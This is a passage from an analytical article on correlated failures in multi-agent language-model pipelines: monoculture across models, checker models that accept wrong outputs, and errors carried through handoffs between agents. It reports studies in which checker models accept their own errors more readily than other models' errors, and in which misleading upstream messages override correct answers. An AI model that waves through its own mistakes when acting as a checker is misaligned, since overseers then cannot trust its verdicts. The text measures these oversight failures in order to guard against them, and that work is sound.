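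The authors are more definite about the Hugging Face leaderboard. When they described each model by two abilities instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. These tended to match the models' developers and families, rather than their overall accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. The authors decided that a null model should not count the effects of a common origin as part of the baseline, since common origin is part of what people mean by monoculture. They therefore reject the two-ability version and conclude that some monoculture exists.

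In Kim and colleagues' study, hard questions and tempting wrong options can account for much of the average agreement of 0.60 or 0.423, because they raise agreement for pairs of every kind. They do not so easily explain the differences between pairs. For example, two Hugging Face models with the same architecture agree 7.6 points more often than two otherwise similar models with different architectures. The trend with accuracy is less certain than these differences, because the questions that two models both get wrong change as the models improve. Jo and colleagues do not report a test of that trend under their own null model, so it is still unclear whether better models will share more of their blind spots.

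Their guidelines ask analysts to justify their choice of models and questions, using what they know about who built the models. Analysts should decide from theory, before looking at the fit, whether agreement due to ability, difficulty or shared training counts as expected. They should then repeat the analysis with every null model they consider reasonable and look for the cause of any differences in the results.

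The first decision is easier for someone running a pair of agents than for someone studying the whole industry. An operator who wants to know how often both agents will fail doesn't need a null model. The raw co-failure rate is enough because it includes failures caused by task difficulty and failures caused by shared training, and the backup is equally useless in either case. Adjusting for difficulty becomes useful when the operator is considering a replacement. The relevant "other models" are then the ones that could take over the job at an acceptable price, and a task is hard if most of those fail on it too.

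Such an operator could run perhaps a dozen candidate models on the same tasks, estimate difficulty without the current pair's results, and compare the pair's joint failures with what the candidates' results predict. Multiple-choice leaderboards are a poor substitute. The models Kim and colleagues studied all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and they answered exam questions without using tools or reading another agent's work.

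## When the downstream agent checks the upstream agent's work

Operators often have the downstream agent check the upstream agent's output instead of continuing the task. The checker accepts or rejects the output without seeing the right answer. If the two agents share weaknesses, the checker may miss the errors the upstream agent makes.

The most important quantity here is the false acceptance rate, the probability that the checker accepts an output given that the output is wrong. The false rejection rate is the probability that it rejects an output given that the output is right. Suppose the upstream VAT agent gets 200 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and the checker accepts 60 of those 200 and rejects 40 of the 800 correct ones. Its false acceptance rate is 30% and its false rejection rate is 5%.

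The share of accepted invoices that are wrong is a different quantity, which depends on the upstream agent's accuracy as well as on the checker. The checker accepted 820 invoices, 60 of them wrong, so this share is 7.3%. If the upstream agent had got only 20 invoices wrong and the checker's two rates had stayed the same, the share would have been 0.6%.

A co-failure table can describe such a pair if a wrong verdict counts as the checker's failure, but the table's odds ratio is then misleading. A checker that accepted 90% of invoices at random, without reading them, would wrongly accept 180 of the 200 bad ones and wrongly reject 80 of the 800 good ones. The odds ratio would be 81, although this checker shares no weaknesses with the upstream agent.

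### Lenient checkers and plausible errors

A better test is to compare how often a checker accepts its own model's errors with how often it accepts other models' errors, since general leniency raises both rates. However, some models' errors are harder to spot than others', whichever model is checking.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. The checkers caught weak models' errors more often than strong models' errors. Problem difficulty mainly affected whether they recognised correct solutions, and had no consistent effect on how many errors they caught.

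A better upstream agent may not help as much as its benchmark score suggests. Suppose an upgrade cuts the upstream failure rate from 20% to 10%, but the remaining errors are more plausible and the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%. The share of tasks where a wrong output passes the check then falls only from 6% to 5%.

Plausible errors can also look like favouritism. In this invented example, a strong and a weak model each check wrong answers from both:

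| | Accepts strong model's errors | Accepts weak model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model as checker | 67% | 50% |
| Weak model as checker | 80% | 67% |

Neither model is more or less likely to accept an error because the error is its own. The strong model accepts its own errors more often than the weak model's, and the weak model accepts its own less often than the strong model's, because both checkers have twice the odds of accepting the strong model's errors (2 compared with 1 for the strong checker, and 4 compared with 2 for the weak one). The weak checker also accepts errors from both models more often than the strong checker does.

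### Wrong answers from six models

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such a crossed design with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models first answered questions from five datasets. The researchers then gave each wrong answer, unchanged, to all six models to judge, using the same prompt and hiding which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 answers. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a false one.

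They fitted a logistic regression to the judgments:

log odds of acceptance = checker + author + dataset + own-error term (if checker and author are the same model) + random effects

The checker term accounts for each checker's general leniency, and the author term for how plausible each model's errors are. The random effects account for some questions and individual inputs being accepted more often than others, and for a checker being unusually lenient on one question, whoever answered it. Each checker has a separate own-error term, and estimating these terms requires at least three models. With two models, as in the invented example, the four rates give only the average of the two terms.

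The table shows the resulting odds ratios. A value of 1 would mean that the checker treats its own model's errors the same as other models' errors. The last two columns come from a smaller follow-up experiment and show how many percentage points more often each checker accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Checker | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Own wrong answers | Own correct answers |
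|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | +18.7 | +4.8 |

All six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors. If a checker accepts half of other models' errors on a typical question, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that it accepts 70% of its own, and an odds ratio of 8.53 means 90%.

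General leniency was also a serious problem. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted an average of 73% of the wrong ones across the five datasets, with a range from 68% on SLAKE to 76% on MedXpert-QA. The paper's abstract gives the average as 71%. The balanced accuracies that Jin and colleagues report imply that the same checkers accepted about 84% of correct answers. Acceptance is therefore very weak evidence that an answer is correct. About 41% of the models' first answers were correct, and the share among accepted answers would be only about 45%.

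### Self-preference or a repeated mistake

Jin and colleagues tested whether models accept their own errors because they prefer their own answers in general. They took equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each model, 1,200 in all, and had the six models judge them again. On average, the models favoured their own wrong answers by 17.6 percentage points and their own correct answers by 10.5. The researchers conclude that general self-preference cannot fully explain why models accept their own errors.

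The 7.1-point difference is statistically significant, but without one model, Gemma-4-E4B, it would average 3.3 points. It also depends on the scale. When measured in odds instead of percentage points, the preference was slightly stronger for correct answers than for wrong ones in four of the six models, and no single model's difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Ordinary self-preference could therefore explain much of the effect.

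The models also tend to make the same mistake twice. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve 1,503 such questions again, it got 8% right, and about three-quarters of its new answers repeated the original error or were compatible with it. A checker that solved each question itself and compared the results accepted about 90% of wrong answers, which is worse than asking whether the answer was correct. So a checker can miss an error even when the answer it is checking doesn't influence it.

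Jin and colleagues propose a different procedure, MirageCheck, for answers that the checker has initially accepted. The model solves the question again and turns any disagreement between the two answers into a specific question about the image. A fresh session answers that question without seeing either original answer, and another session decides which original answer the fresh session's response supports. The false-acceptance rate fell to 40%, but the reported balanced accuracies imply that the false-rejection rate rose from about 16% to 38%. Much of the drop in false acceptances therefore comes from a stricter checker, though balanced accuracy rose from 55.5% to 61.2%.

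Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% after five rounds of feeding the ordinary checker's verdicts back to the answering model. With MirageCheck it was 41.3%, so the better checker prevented the drop but produced no real gain.

The experiment cannot show how large the own-error effect is for bigger models or for tasks without images. Two of the six models, Gemma-4-E4B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, come from Google. Adding a same-vendor term to the regression would show whether a checker also favours errors from a related model.

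### Can past joint failures predict a lenient judge?

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), Kuai, Jiang and colleagues used models' joint failures on an exam to try to predict which checkers an operator should avoid. They tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in biology and psychology, and computed two indices for each pair of models.

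The Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) looks for joint failures on easy questions. For each question, the researchers calculated the share d of the other 16 models that failed it. They used d to predict the failure probabilities of the two models in the pair, p₁ and p₂. The index is

BEI = average over questions of (1 − d)ʷ × (both fail − p₁p₂)

where "both fail" is 1 if both models failed and 0 otherwise. The exponent w controls how strongly easy questions dominate. With w = 1, a joint failure on a question that 10% of models fail, with p₁ and p₂ also at 10%, adds 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89 to the sum. If all three figures are 80%, it adds only 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.07.

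The other index, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), measures agreement on wrong answers. It uses the other models' errors to estimate how likely models are to choose each wrong option, and from this the probability m that two models choosing independently would pick the same one. Each question that both models failed contributes −ln m × (match − m), where "match" is 1 if they chose the same option and 0 otherwise. The index is the sum of these contributions divided by the total number of questions. Unlike the leaderboard measure of agreement among joint errors, it gives little weight to matches on a wrong option that most models choose.

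This correction is incomplete because the researchers add one to the count for every wrong option to avoid probabilities of zero. On a question with nine wrong options, the estimated m would be only 0.48 even if all 16 other models picked the same wrong option. Some of the apparent excess may therefore still come from tempting options.

Meta's base models Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest value of any pair on both indices. On BEI, every other pair in the top ten was two Llama models, two Qwen models, or one of each. On CIG, the second-highest pair was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5 were also near the top.

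The researchers then had some of the models judge the others' answers to 1,000 law and business questions. They defined over-endorsement as the share of accepted answers, across all models, that were correct, minus the same share for one particular model. Over-endorsement was higher for pairs with a higher BEI (rank correlation 0.51) or CIG (0.52). The indices also predicted over-endorsement on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.46. BEI's correlation on MATH-500 was significant for only one of the six values of w they tried, w = 1.

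These correlations may have a simpler explanation. The researchers define over-endorsement by the share of accepted answers that are correct, not by the false acceptance rate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. Among accepted answers, 95% are correct if the model is right 90% of the time, but only 77% if it is right 60% of the time. The judge would appear to over-endorse the weaker model even though its acceptance rates are the same for both.

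Weaker models also have more failures to share with the judge, which can raise BEI and CIG. The comparison measures fit this explanation. The Jaccard overlap of failures, which also tends to rise when the judged model fails more, had a correlation of 0.43 with over-endorsement. The ordinary correlation between failures (0.06), the correlation adjusted for difficulty (0.15) and the rate of agreement among joint errors (−0.11) barely predicted it. Recomputing the result with false acceptance rates would settle the question without new model calls.

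The sample is also small. The published p-values correspond to about 34 pairs of judge and judged model on the law and business questions and 26 on MATH-500. Two judges would produce that many pairs, but Kuai and colleagues describe three.

They also used the indices to combine three judges' verdicts, giving less weight to a judge that was closely linked to the other judges or to the model being judged:

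| | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weights based on judges' accuracy | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Weights based on accuracy and the two indices | 88.2% | 89.6% |

The reported gain in accuracy over the majority vote is 3.5 points, but weighting by accuracy alone already achieves 3.4 of them. With three judges, if none has more than half of the total weight, any two outvote the third, as in a majority vote. If one does, its verdict always wins. Assuming that the weighted vote accepts an answer at half of the total weight, the whole improvement must come from following a single judge at least some of the time.

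### A second reviewer from another company

A reviewer can also search a document for errors instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 Korean-language items, divided equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, according to Song's logs, and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. In 900 sessions, reviewers tried to find these errors. Some reviewers were also Opus 4.6, in various settings, and others were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

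The main comparison involves reviewers that saw only the item, in a new session. In the first run, the same-model reviewer found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Counting a missed error as a failure gives this table:

| | GPT-5.4 misses | GPT-5.4 finds |
|---|---|---|
| Same-model reviewer misses | 65 | 29 |
| Same-model reviewer finds | 21 | 35 |

Together the two reviewers found 85 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by the same model found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference. Each figure is the highest for its type of pair among the combinations of runs that Song tried, but even the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found more errors than the best same-model pair.

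The reviewers' misses were still positively associated. If they had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors instead of 85. The odds ratio is 3.7 for the mixed pair and roughly 6 or 12 for the two same-model reviews, depending on which later run supplied the second review. This suggests that changing the model reduced the association, but the counts are too small to be sure.

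GPT-5.4 may also be a better reviewer. On the 29 items without a failed session, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors, and one review by each model found 56.6%. That difference could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3 points). Two GPT-5.4 reviews therefore achieved most of the mixed pair's gain over two same-model reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, came from another company but did no better than the same-model reviewer on the combined score for precision and errors found.

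Two GPT-5.4 reviews also don't isolate reviewer ability, because both come from a different model than the one that wrote the items. To separate the effect of ability from the effect of using a different model, GPT-5.4 would also need to write a set of items, and both models would need to review both sets.

Another limitation is that the author model in Song's experiment inserted the errors on request. The experiment therefore does not directly test whether a model overlooks mistakes it made unknowingly, which is the main concern about shared weaknesses. If a reviewer found one of the author model's unintended mistakes, the scoring counted it as a false positive.

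The records of the same-model reviews are also weak. Song excluded one run of 30 sessions, in which the model reviewed its work in the original conversation, because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. He also excluded 14 failed calls to the other models. The remaining 330 same-model sessions have no raw model output, and in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. Half of the main comparison depends on these records, which Song describes as unverified.

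Some of the possible errors would favour GPT-5.4. The matching program compared findings with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of their matches. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, although none of its findings mentions them.

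Song also looked for the effect in an existing dataset of 900 model responses, 649 of them wrong. Replacing one of two same-model checks with a check by Claude 3 Opus increased the share of errors found by only 0.5 percentage points (−1.2 to 2.2).

### Why frontier judges seem to overlap so little

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports much less overlap. Each of its benchmark's 2,458 cases pairs a research report or a record of a coding agent's work with one specific requirement. The judge decides whether the output meets the requirement, and human annotators supplied the correct answers. Among three leading models of spring 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7), the average overlap of errors was 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that failures depend more on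 the individual judge than on the difficulty of the requirement.

These judges made few errors, and two short lists of errors overlap little even when the errors are clearly associated. For the next table, we assume that the reported figure is a Jaccard overlap and treat each judge's error rate as 100% minus its balanced accuracy, so the last two rows are approximate.

| | Overlap | Expected if independent | Odds ratio |
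|---|---|---|---|
| Song, errors found | 41% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Song, errors missed | 57% | 43% | 3.7 |
| Peng and colleagues, research reports | 16% | 4% | about 6 |
| Peng and colleagues, coding | 21% | 7% | about 5 |

The first two rows describe the same two reviewers and the same 150 errors, but the overlap is 41% or 57% depending on whether one counts the errors they found or the ones they missed. Measured by the odds ratio, the frontier judges are at least as closely associated as Song's reviewers. Overlap is higher for coding than for research reports, but this also seems to reflect a higher error rate rather than a closer link. The choice of measure therefore accounts for most of the apparent disagreement. Task type may matter too, but these studies can't establish that because their models, tasks and definitions of an error all differ.

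Peng and colleagues also addressed a different question from the study of medical images. They compared three judges with one another, and none judged its own output, so their result doesn't show whether a checker overlooks its own model's errors.

The overlap of all errors can mislead even someone choosing a second judge, because it combines false acceptances with false rejections. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding tasks, while the other two judges were more permissive. Suppose a strict judge wrongly rejects 60 outputs and wrongly accepts 10, while a permissive judge wrongly rejects 10 and wrongly accepts 60. Suppose also that they have 10 false acceptances and 10 false rejections in common. They then share 20 of 120 distinct errors, an overlap of 17%. But if the operator accepts only what both judges accept, the same 10 wrong outputs get through as with the strict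 judge alone.

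## Errors passed down the chain through the handoff

When an upstream agent makes an error, a downstream agent that continues the task builds on it, and one wrong figure can become several. The downstream agent's failures then depend on the upstream agent's failures, even if the two models have nothing in common. A checker that accepts wrong work lets the error through but doesn't add to it.

In the VAT chain, for example, wrong handoffs alone could account for all the joint failures beyond the 60 that independence predicts. With the same symbols as before, b = a·d₁ + (1 − a)·d₀, so the covariance is

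a·d₁ − a·b = a(1 − a)(d₁ − d₀)

A misleading handoff widens the gap between d₁ and d₀, but so do hard tasks.

### What a trace leaves out

A trace is a log of what each agent did, in order. It contains only one handoff per task, so it cannot show how the downstream agent would have done with a different one. Even when the downstream agent gives the same wrong answer as the upstream agent, the match is weak evidence that the handoff caused the error. In the study of medical images, models that solved a question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer often gave the same wrong answer.

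In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) used logs from six collections of agent runs to try to reconstruct which earlier steps each step had used. At best, the logs show that two steps touched the same file or database row, which is evidence of access but not of reliance. Zhao then compared the reconstructed links with fake ones that kept the same number of links per step but pointed to other earlier steps. The fake links predicted failure as well as the reconstructed ones, with an average difference of 0.0003 in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. The result is narrow because two of the four features in the test could not change when the links moved.

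### Three handoffs for one task

Measuring propagation requires changing only the handoff. For each task, the experimenter runs the downstream agent with a correct upstream output, with an incorrect one, and with none. Comparing a chain to two separate agents, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did, is a weaker test because the agents' instructions may also differ.

Three rates describe the results:

- The wrongful override rate is the share of tasks that the downstream agent fails although its handoff is correct.
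- The correction rate is the share that it gets right although its handoff is incorrect.
- The transmission rate is the share that it fails with the incorrect handoff and gets right with the correct one.

They add up to 100% unless some tasks come out right *only* with the incorrect handoff, which should be rare.

The table below gives counts, again invented, for the experiment on the 1,000 VAT invoices. Each cell is the number of invoices on which the downstream agent fails.

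| | Correct handoff | No handoff | Incorrect handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 invoices the upstream agent fails | 70 | 110 | 150 |
| 800 invoices it gets right | 150 | 200 | 480 |

The original co-failure table contained only two of these six numbers, the 150 at the top right and the 150 at the bottom left. Based on those two, the downstream failure rate was 75% after an upstream failure and 18.75% after an upstream success, a gap of 56.25 percentage points.

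When every invoice has a correct handoff, the two rates are 35% and 18.75%. The downstream agent no longer receives upstream errors, so the remaining gap of 16.25 points must come from shared difficulty or shared weakness. The other 40 points of the original gap came from propagated errors. The covariance falls from 0.09 to 0.026 and the odds ratio from 13 to 2.3.

The split depends slightly on which handoff the experimenter holds fixed. If every invoice has an incorrect handoff, the rates are 75% and 60%, so 15 points of association remain and the other 41.25 points are attributed to propagation.

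On the 200 invoices that the upstream agent fails, the wrongful override rate is 35%, the transmission rate 40% and the correction rate 25%. Transmission accounts for 80 of the 150 joint failures. We can use the runs without a handoff to divide these 80 further, if we assume that no invoice does better with a worse handoff. The downstream agent would have got 40 of them right by itself, so the wrong handoff caused those failures. It would have failed the other 40 anyway and needed a correct handoff to succeed. Deleting the wrong handoffs would prevent only the first 40 failures, while correcting them would prevent all 80.

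The hard part of the design is getting incorrect handoffs for the 800 invoices that the upstream agent got right. The experimenter has to write them or take them from another model, and clumsy errors would make transmission look lower than it is. Some outcomes also vary randomly between runs, so each condition has to be run several times.

### Reversing the conclusion of a message

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. Five downstream models wrote database queries and answered reading questions from five benchmarks. The models had their own evidence, such as the relevant passages, along with either the upstream agent's original message, a version rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion, or no message.

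The researchers first found the tasks that each downstream model could solve from its evidence alone in at least two of three runs. When it also saw the original message, it got 297 of these 2,667 tasks wrong, or 11.1%. The highest rate for any combination of model and benchmark was 32%. (They call this an override, meaning that the message displaced the agent's correct answer. It corresponds to the misled part of transmission and not to the wrongful override of a correct input.)

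The abstract presents the 32% as the effect of an incorrect message, but that figure also counts tasks where the message was correct. The researchers knew whether the upstream answer was right for 279 of the changes, and 250 of those followed a wrong answer. The rate for incorrect messages alone must therefore be higher than 32%.

Of the 82 changes the researchers examined, 77 ended in the upstream agent's specific wrong answer. In tests with reversed messages, accuracy fell in all 11 combinations when the researchers corrupted a correct conclusion and rose in all 11 when they corrected a wrong one. These results show that the two models were not just making the same mistake by coincidence. Changing only the final answer and one sentence had a significant effect in four of nine combinations, so the supporting reasoning probably matters as well.

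On the database tasks, gpt-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers after reading the message and two in a control with the same number of calls but no message, so asking the model again does not explain the losses. Neither calling the message an "unverified tool output" nor telling the model to put its evidence first made a detectable difference.

Removing messages is risky unless the operator knows which ones are wrong. Removing wrong messages raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 points on three benchmarks, but removing correct ones lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Gong and colleagues estimate that a detector would lower overall accuracy on the database tasks unless at least 66% of the messages it removed were wrong. On one of the reading benchmarks, they estimate that threshold at 94%.

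Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) argue in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that a wrong input influences a model more than a correct one does. They had four small models answer a question, showed them invented answers from six peers and asked again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were split and 51.5% when all six were right.

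However, the split group already had three peers behind the correct answer and one behind each of three wrong ones. Making the group unanimously correct added three votes for the correct answer, while making it unanimously wrong removed that answer's three votes and put all six peers behind one wrong answer, which is a much bigger change. The questions that models first got wrong were probably harder too, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its correct answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones.

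### A planted figure in a financial report

Longer chains give an error more chances to change form. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks whether the report is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings.

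One experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, and planted 346 errors in the researcher agent's output. Most were dollar amounts raised or lowered by 15% to 40%. Because a program chose the errors, the difficulty of the questions cannot explain why those errors turned up later in the chain.

In one experiment, researchers compared three arrangements of four agents, all running gemini-2.5-flash. The first had no checks, the second had a check after the last agent, and the third had a check after each of the first three agents, with corrections passed to the next agent. The check was a program that compared numbers with reference values. The table shows the share of planted errors still present at each point.

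| | No checks | Check at the end | Check after each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| After the analyst | 92.2% | not given | 70.2% |
| After the writer | 65.9% | not given | 24.6% |
| Final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |

The early checks worked, but in about a third of the cases they caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one.

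Singh and Pawar model the chain as a sequence of states in which an error turns from a raw fact into a calculation and then into narrative. They report that an error has a 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% chance of slipping past the checks at the three successive boundaries. The product of these probabilities predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but the measured rate is 16.2%. They conclude that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable by the time they reach the narrative.

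### Did the errors become unrecoverable?

The researchers calculated the 89.3% escape rate from all 346 planted errors, although only 85 were still present in the writer's text, so it does not measure how hard errors in prose are to catch. The third check caught 37 errors. If all 37 were among those 85, the check caught 44% of the errors it could have caught. Calculated this way, the three escape rates are about 22%, 26% and 56%. Errors in prose are still harder to catch, but a check can catch many of them.

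The multiplication fails because all three checks used the same matching program, and it usually could not match an error later if it had failed to the first time. The first check caught 261 errors and missed 85, and the two later checks caught only five of those 85. All three checks therefore missed 80 errors, or 23.1%, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. Singh and Pawar compare their prediction with the share of errors in the final report and attribute the difference to reformatted numbers. But that share also depends on uncaught errors that later agents happened to leave out, and on caught errors that they failed to remove.

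No agent made corrections after the final check, so that check could hardly have reduced the number of errors in the report. The 42-point difference between the last two columns of the table therefore combines the benefit of checking early with the benefit of being able to correct errors at all. In a fair comparison, the final report would go back to the writer with the same corrections.

A separate experiment, with gpt-4o-mini as the agents, measured how easy the errors were to detect. GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. A program with reference values flagged 91.9% and 67.1%. Detection fell, but most errors were still detectable at the end, and the loss was not always permanent. The two methods found 12 errors in the researcher's output, missed them in the writer's draft and found them again in the final report.

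Some of the undetected errors may also have already disappeared. A detector has nothing to flag if the writer leaves out a wrong figure, and about a third of the planted errors in the unchecked chain above had disappeared by that stage. However, the researchers seem to have counted survivors by looking for the planted number itself. That count would miss a growth rate calculated from a wrong figure if the report kept the rate but dropped the figure.

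The reviewer could not recover the true figure because it had no access to the filings. With access, it might have recalculated any number that looked doubtful. The experiment therefore supports checking figures before another agent transforms them, but it doesn't show that nobody can correct them later.

### Estimating the risk that an error has been passed on

Planted errors are useful in a laboratory, but an operator with a live chain doesn't know which handoffs are wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate the risk of each output as the system produces it. For two agents, their formula is

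downstream risk = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − α × upstream risk)

where u is the risk of an error of the downstream agent's own and α is the probability that it accepts an upstream error. In practice, u comes from the model's stated confidence or its word probabilities, and the downstream agent itself reports how far it relied on the message.

The formula assumes that the downstream agent's own errors are independent of the errors it receives. With several upstream agents, it also assumes that their accepted errors are independent of one another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. In the VAT example, u, the downstream agent's failure rate with correct handoffs, is 0.22. The upstream agent fails on 200 invoices. The downstream agent would succeed on 130 of these with a correct handoff, but the incorrect handoff makes it fail on 80 of the 130, so α is 80/130, or 0.615. The formula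 then gives 1 − 0.78 × (1 − 0.615 × 0.2) = 0.316, slightly above the true rate of 0.30, because the agents' own errors fall on the same hard invoices.

Adding upstream risk usually helped identify wrong outputs. In chains of Qwen3-8B agents using stated confidence, AUROC (where 0.5 is no better than guessing) rose from 0.600 to 0.791 on medical questions but only from 0.562 to 0.577 on programming tasks. The median gain for final answers was about 7%.

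When the upstream answer was wrong, downstream agents whose acceptance reports showed the lowest reliance on it repeated the error 5% of the time, compared with 97% for those reporting the highest reliance. However, agents running the same model might have made many of the same errors without receiving the upstream message. Replacing every acceptance report with a fixed value of 1 lowered AUROC by less than 0.01 in seven of nine comparisons, so most of the improvement comes from including upstream uncertainty rather than from adjusting it by reported reliance.

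In this formula a message can only add to the downstream agent's own risk. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, remove this restriction with a method called IE-Prop. It conditions on the text of both agents' outputs, so it works only after the downstream agent has finished. For each handoff it learns two effects on the log odds of a downstream error, one for a correct sender and one for an incorrect sender, and averages them according to the sender's estimated risk:

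log odds = own score + (1 − upstream risk) × effect if correct + upstream risk × effect if incorrect

If a downstream agent has an own score of −1 and effects of −1 and +2, an upstream risk of 0.2 gives log odds of −1.4, or a 20% risk of a downstream error. An upstream risk of 0.8 gives log odds of 0.4, or a 60% risk. IE-Prop does not need the agents' errors to be independent, because it learns from past runs with known outcomes. But it uses each upstream agent's risk separately, so it ignores any correlation between upstream agents.

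IE-Prop predicted errors better than a method that read only the downstream agent's output in 46 of 54 comparisons, although in chains the average gain in AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.030. Carrying risk forward from earlier agents raised the average AUROC from 0.631 to 0.655. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on two datasets and compared it with PropUQ-MAS, which needs no training, on a third. In seven of nine cases, neither method was clearly better.

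Ganguly and colleagues also tested whether the two learned effects represented what their names suggest. If they did, swapping the true labels "correct sender" and "incorrect sender" should make the predictions worse. Swapping them did so in chains, but it made predictions considerably better in a hierarchy of agents. Extra training with the true labels fixed this problem and left ordinary predictions almost unchanged. A method can therefore predict downstream errors from traces about equally well whether or not it attributes them correctly. The researchers rightly describe the effects as predictive associations, not causal ones.

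Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run each task twice, once normally and once with an error added. A judge model scores how much each agent's input and output changed between the two runs. Their method, REPA, estimates how strongly each agent passes a change on, then multiplies these estimates along the chain to predict the change in the final output from the change where the error entered.

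The changes REPA predicted had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final output directly from the added error. REPA was much better at ranking conditions than at predicting the size of a change, where its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. On ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

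REPA's algebra holds even if the agents' unexplained changes are correlated, but these changes are not guaranteed to be small. An error that an agent makes in both runs mostly cancels out, so the method separates propagation from weaknesses the agents share. Its scores measure how much the content changes and are not failure probabilities.

When researchers in the same project gave a factual error to every agent that read the task's shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they gave it to one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. A bad document in a shared database may therefore do far more damage than one bad handoff. However, some of the six workflows used voting or debate, which lets the other agents outweigh the misled one, and a simple chain lacks this protection.

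### When a cleaner handoff helps

Correcting an upstream error prevents a downstream failure only on tasks where the error is transmitted. Of the 200 VAT invoices that the upstream agent gets wrong, the downstream agent corrects 50 and would fail 70 even with a correct handoff, so only the other 80 can improve. A new upstream agent that fixes 100 of the 200 would prevent 40 downstream failures if those 100 were typical, but the number could be anywhere from 0 to 80, depending on which invoices it fixes. Even a perfect upstream agent would lower the downstream failure rate only from 30% to 22%.

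A new agent may also hand over different text on the other invoices. Suppose a candidate fails on 15% of invoices instead of 20%. Its errors are more convincing, so the downstream agent fails after 90% of them, and its correct outputs omit more details, so the downstream agent fails after 20% of those. The downstream failure rate is then 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 30.5%, slightly worse than before, even though the candidate makes fewer errors. The odds ratio rises from 13 to 36 because the candidate's errors are more convincing, but someone comparing the two co-failure tables might wrongly conclude that the candidate shares more weaknesses with the downstream model.

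Real upstream models also greatly change how often the downstream agent fails. In the additional arm of the 18,000-task experiment, mistral-small-24b failed far less often after Grok than after a copy of itself. Gong and colleagues tried four upstream models with accuracies from 37% to 85%. The more accurate models caused fewer downstream losses because they made fewer errors, but their remaining errors could still displace correct answers.

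An operator choosing between upstream models should give each candidate the same tasks, run the same downstream agent on each one's actual output, and compare the final failure rates. If the candidates' own accuracy does not explain the difference, the operator should next compare them on the tasks they all got wrong, to see whose errors are most misleading, and then on the tasks they all got right, to see whose correct work is easiest to use.

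## How shared training and shared vendors could produce common failures

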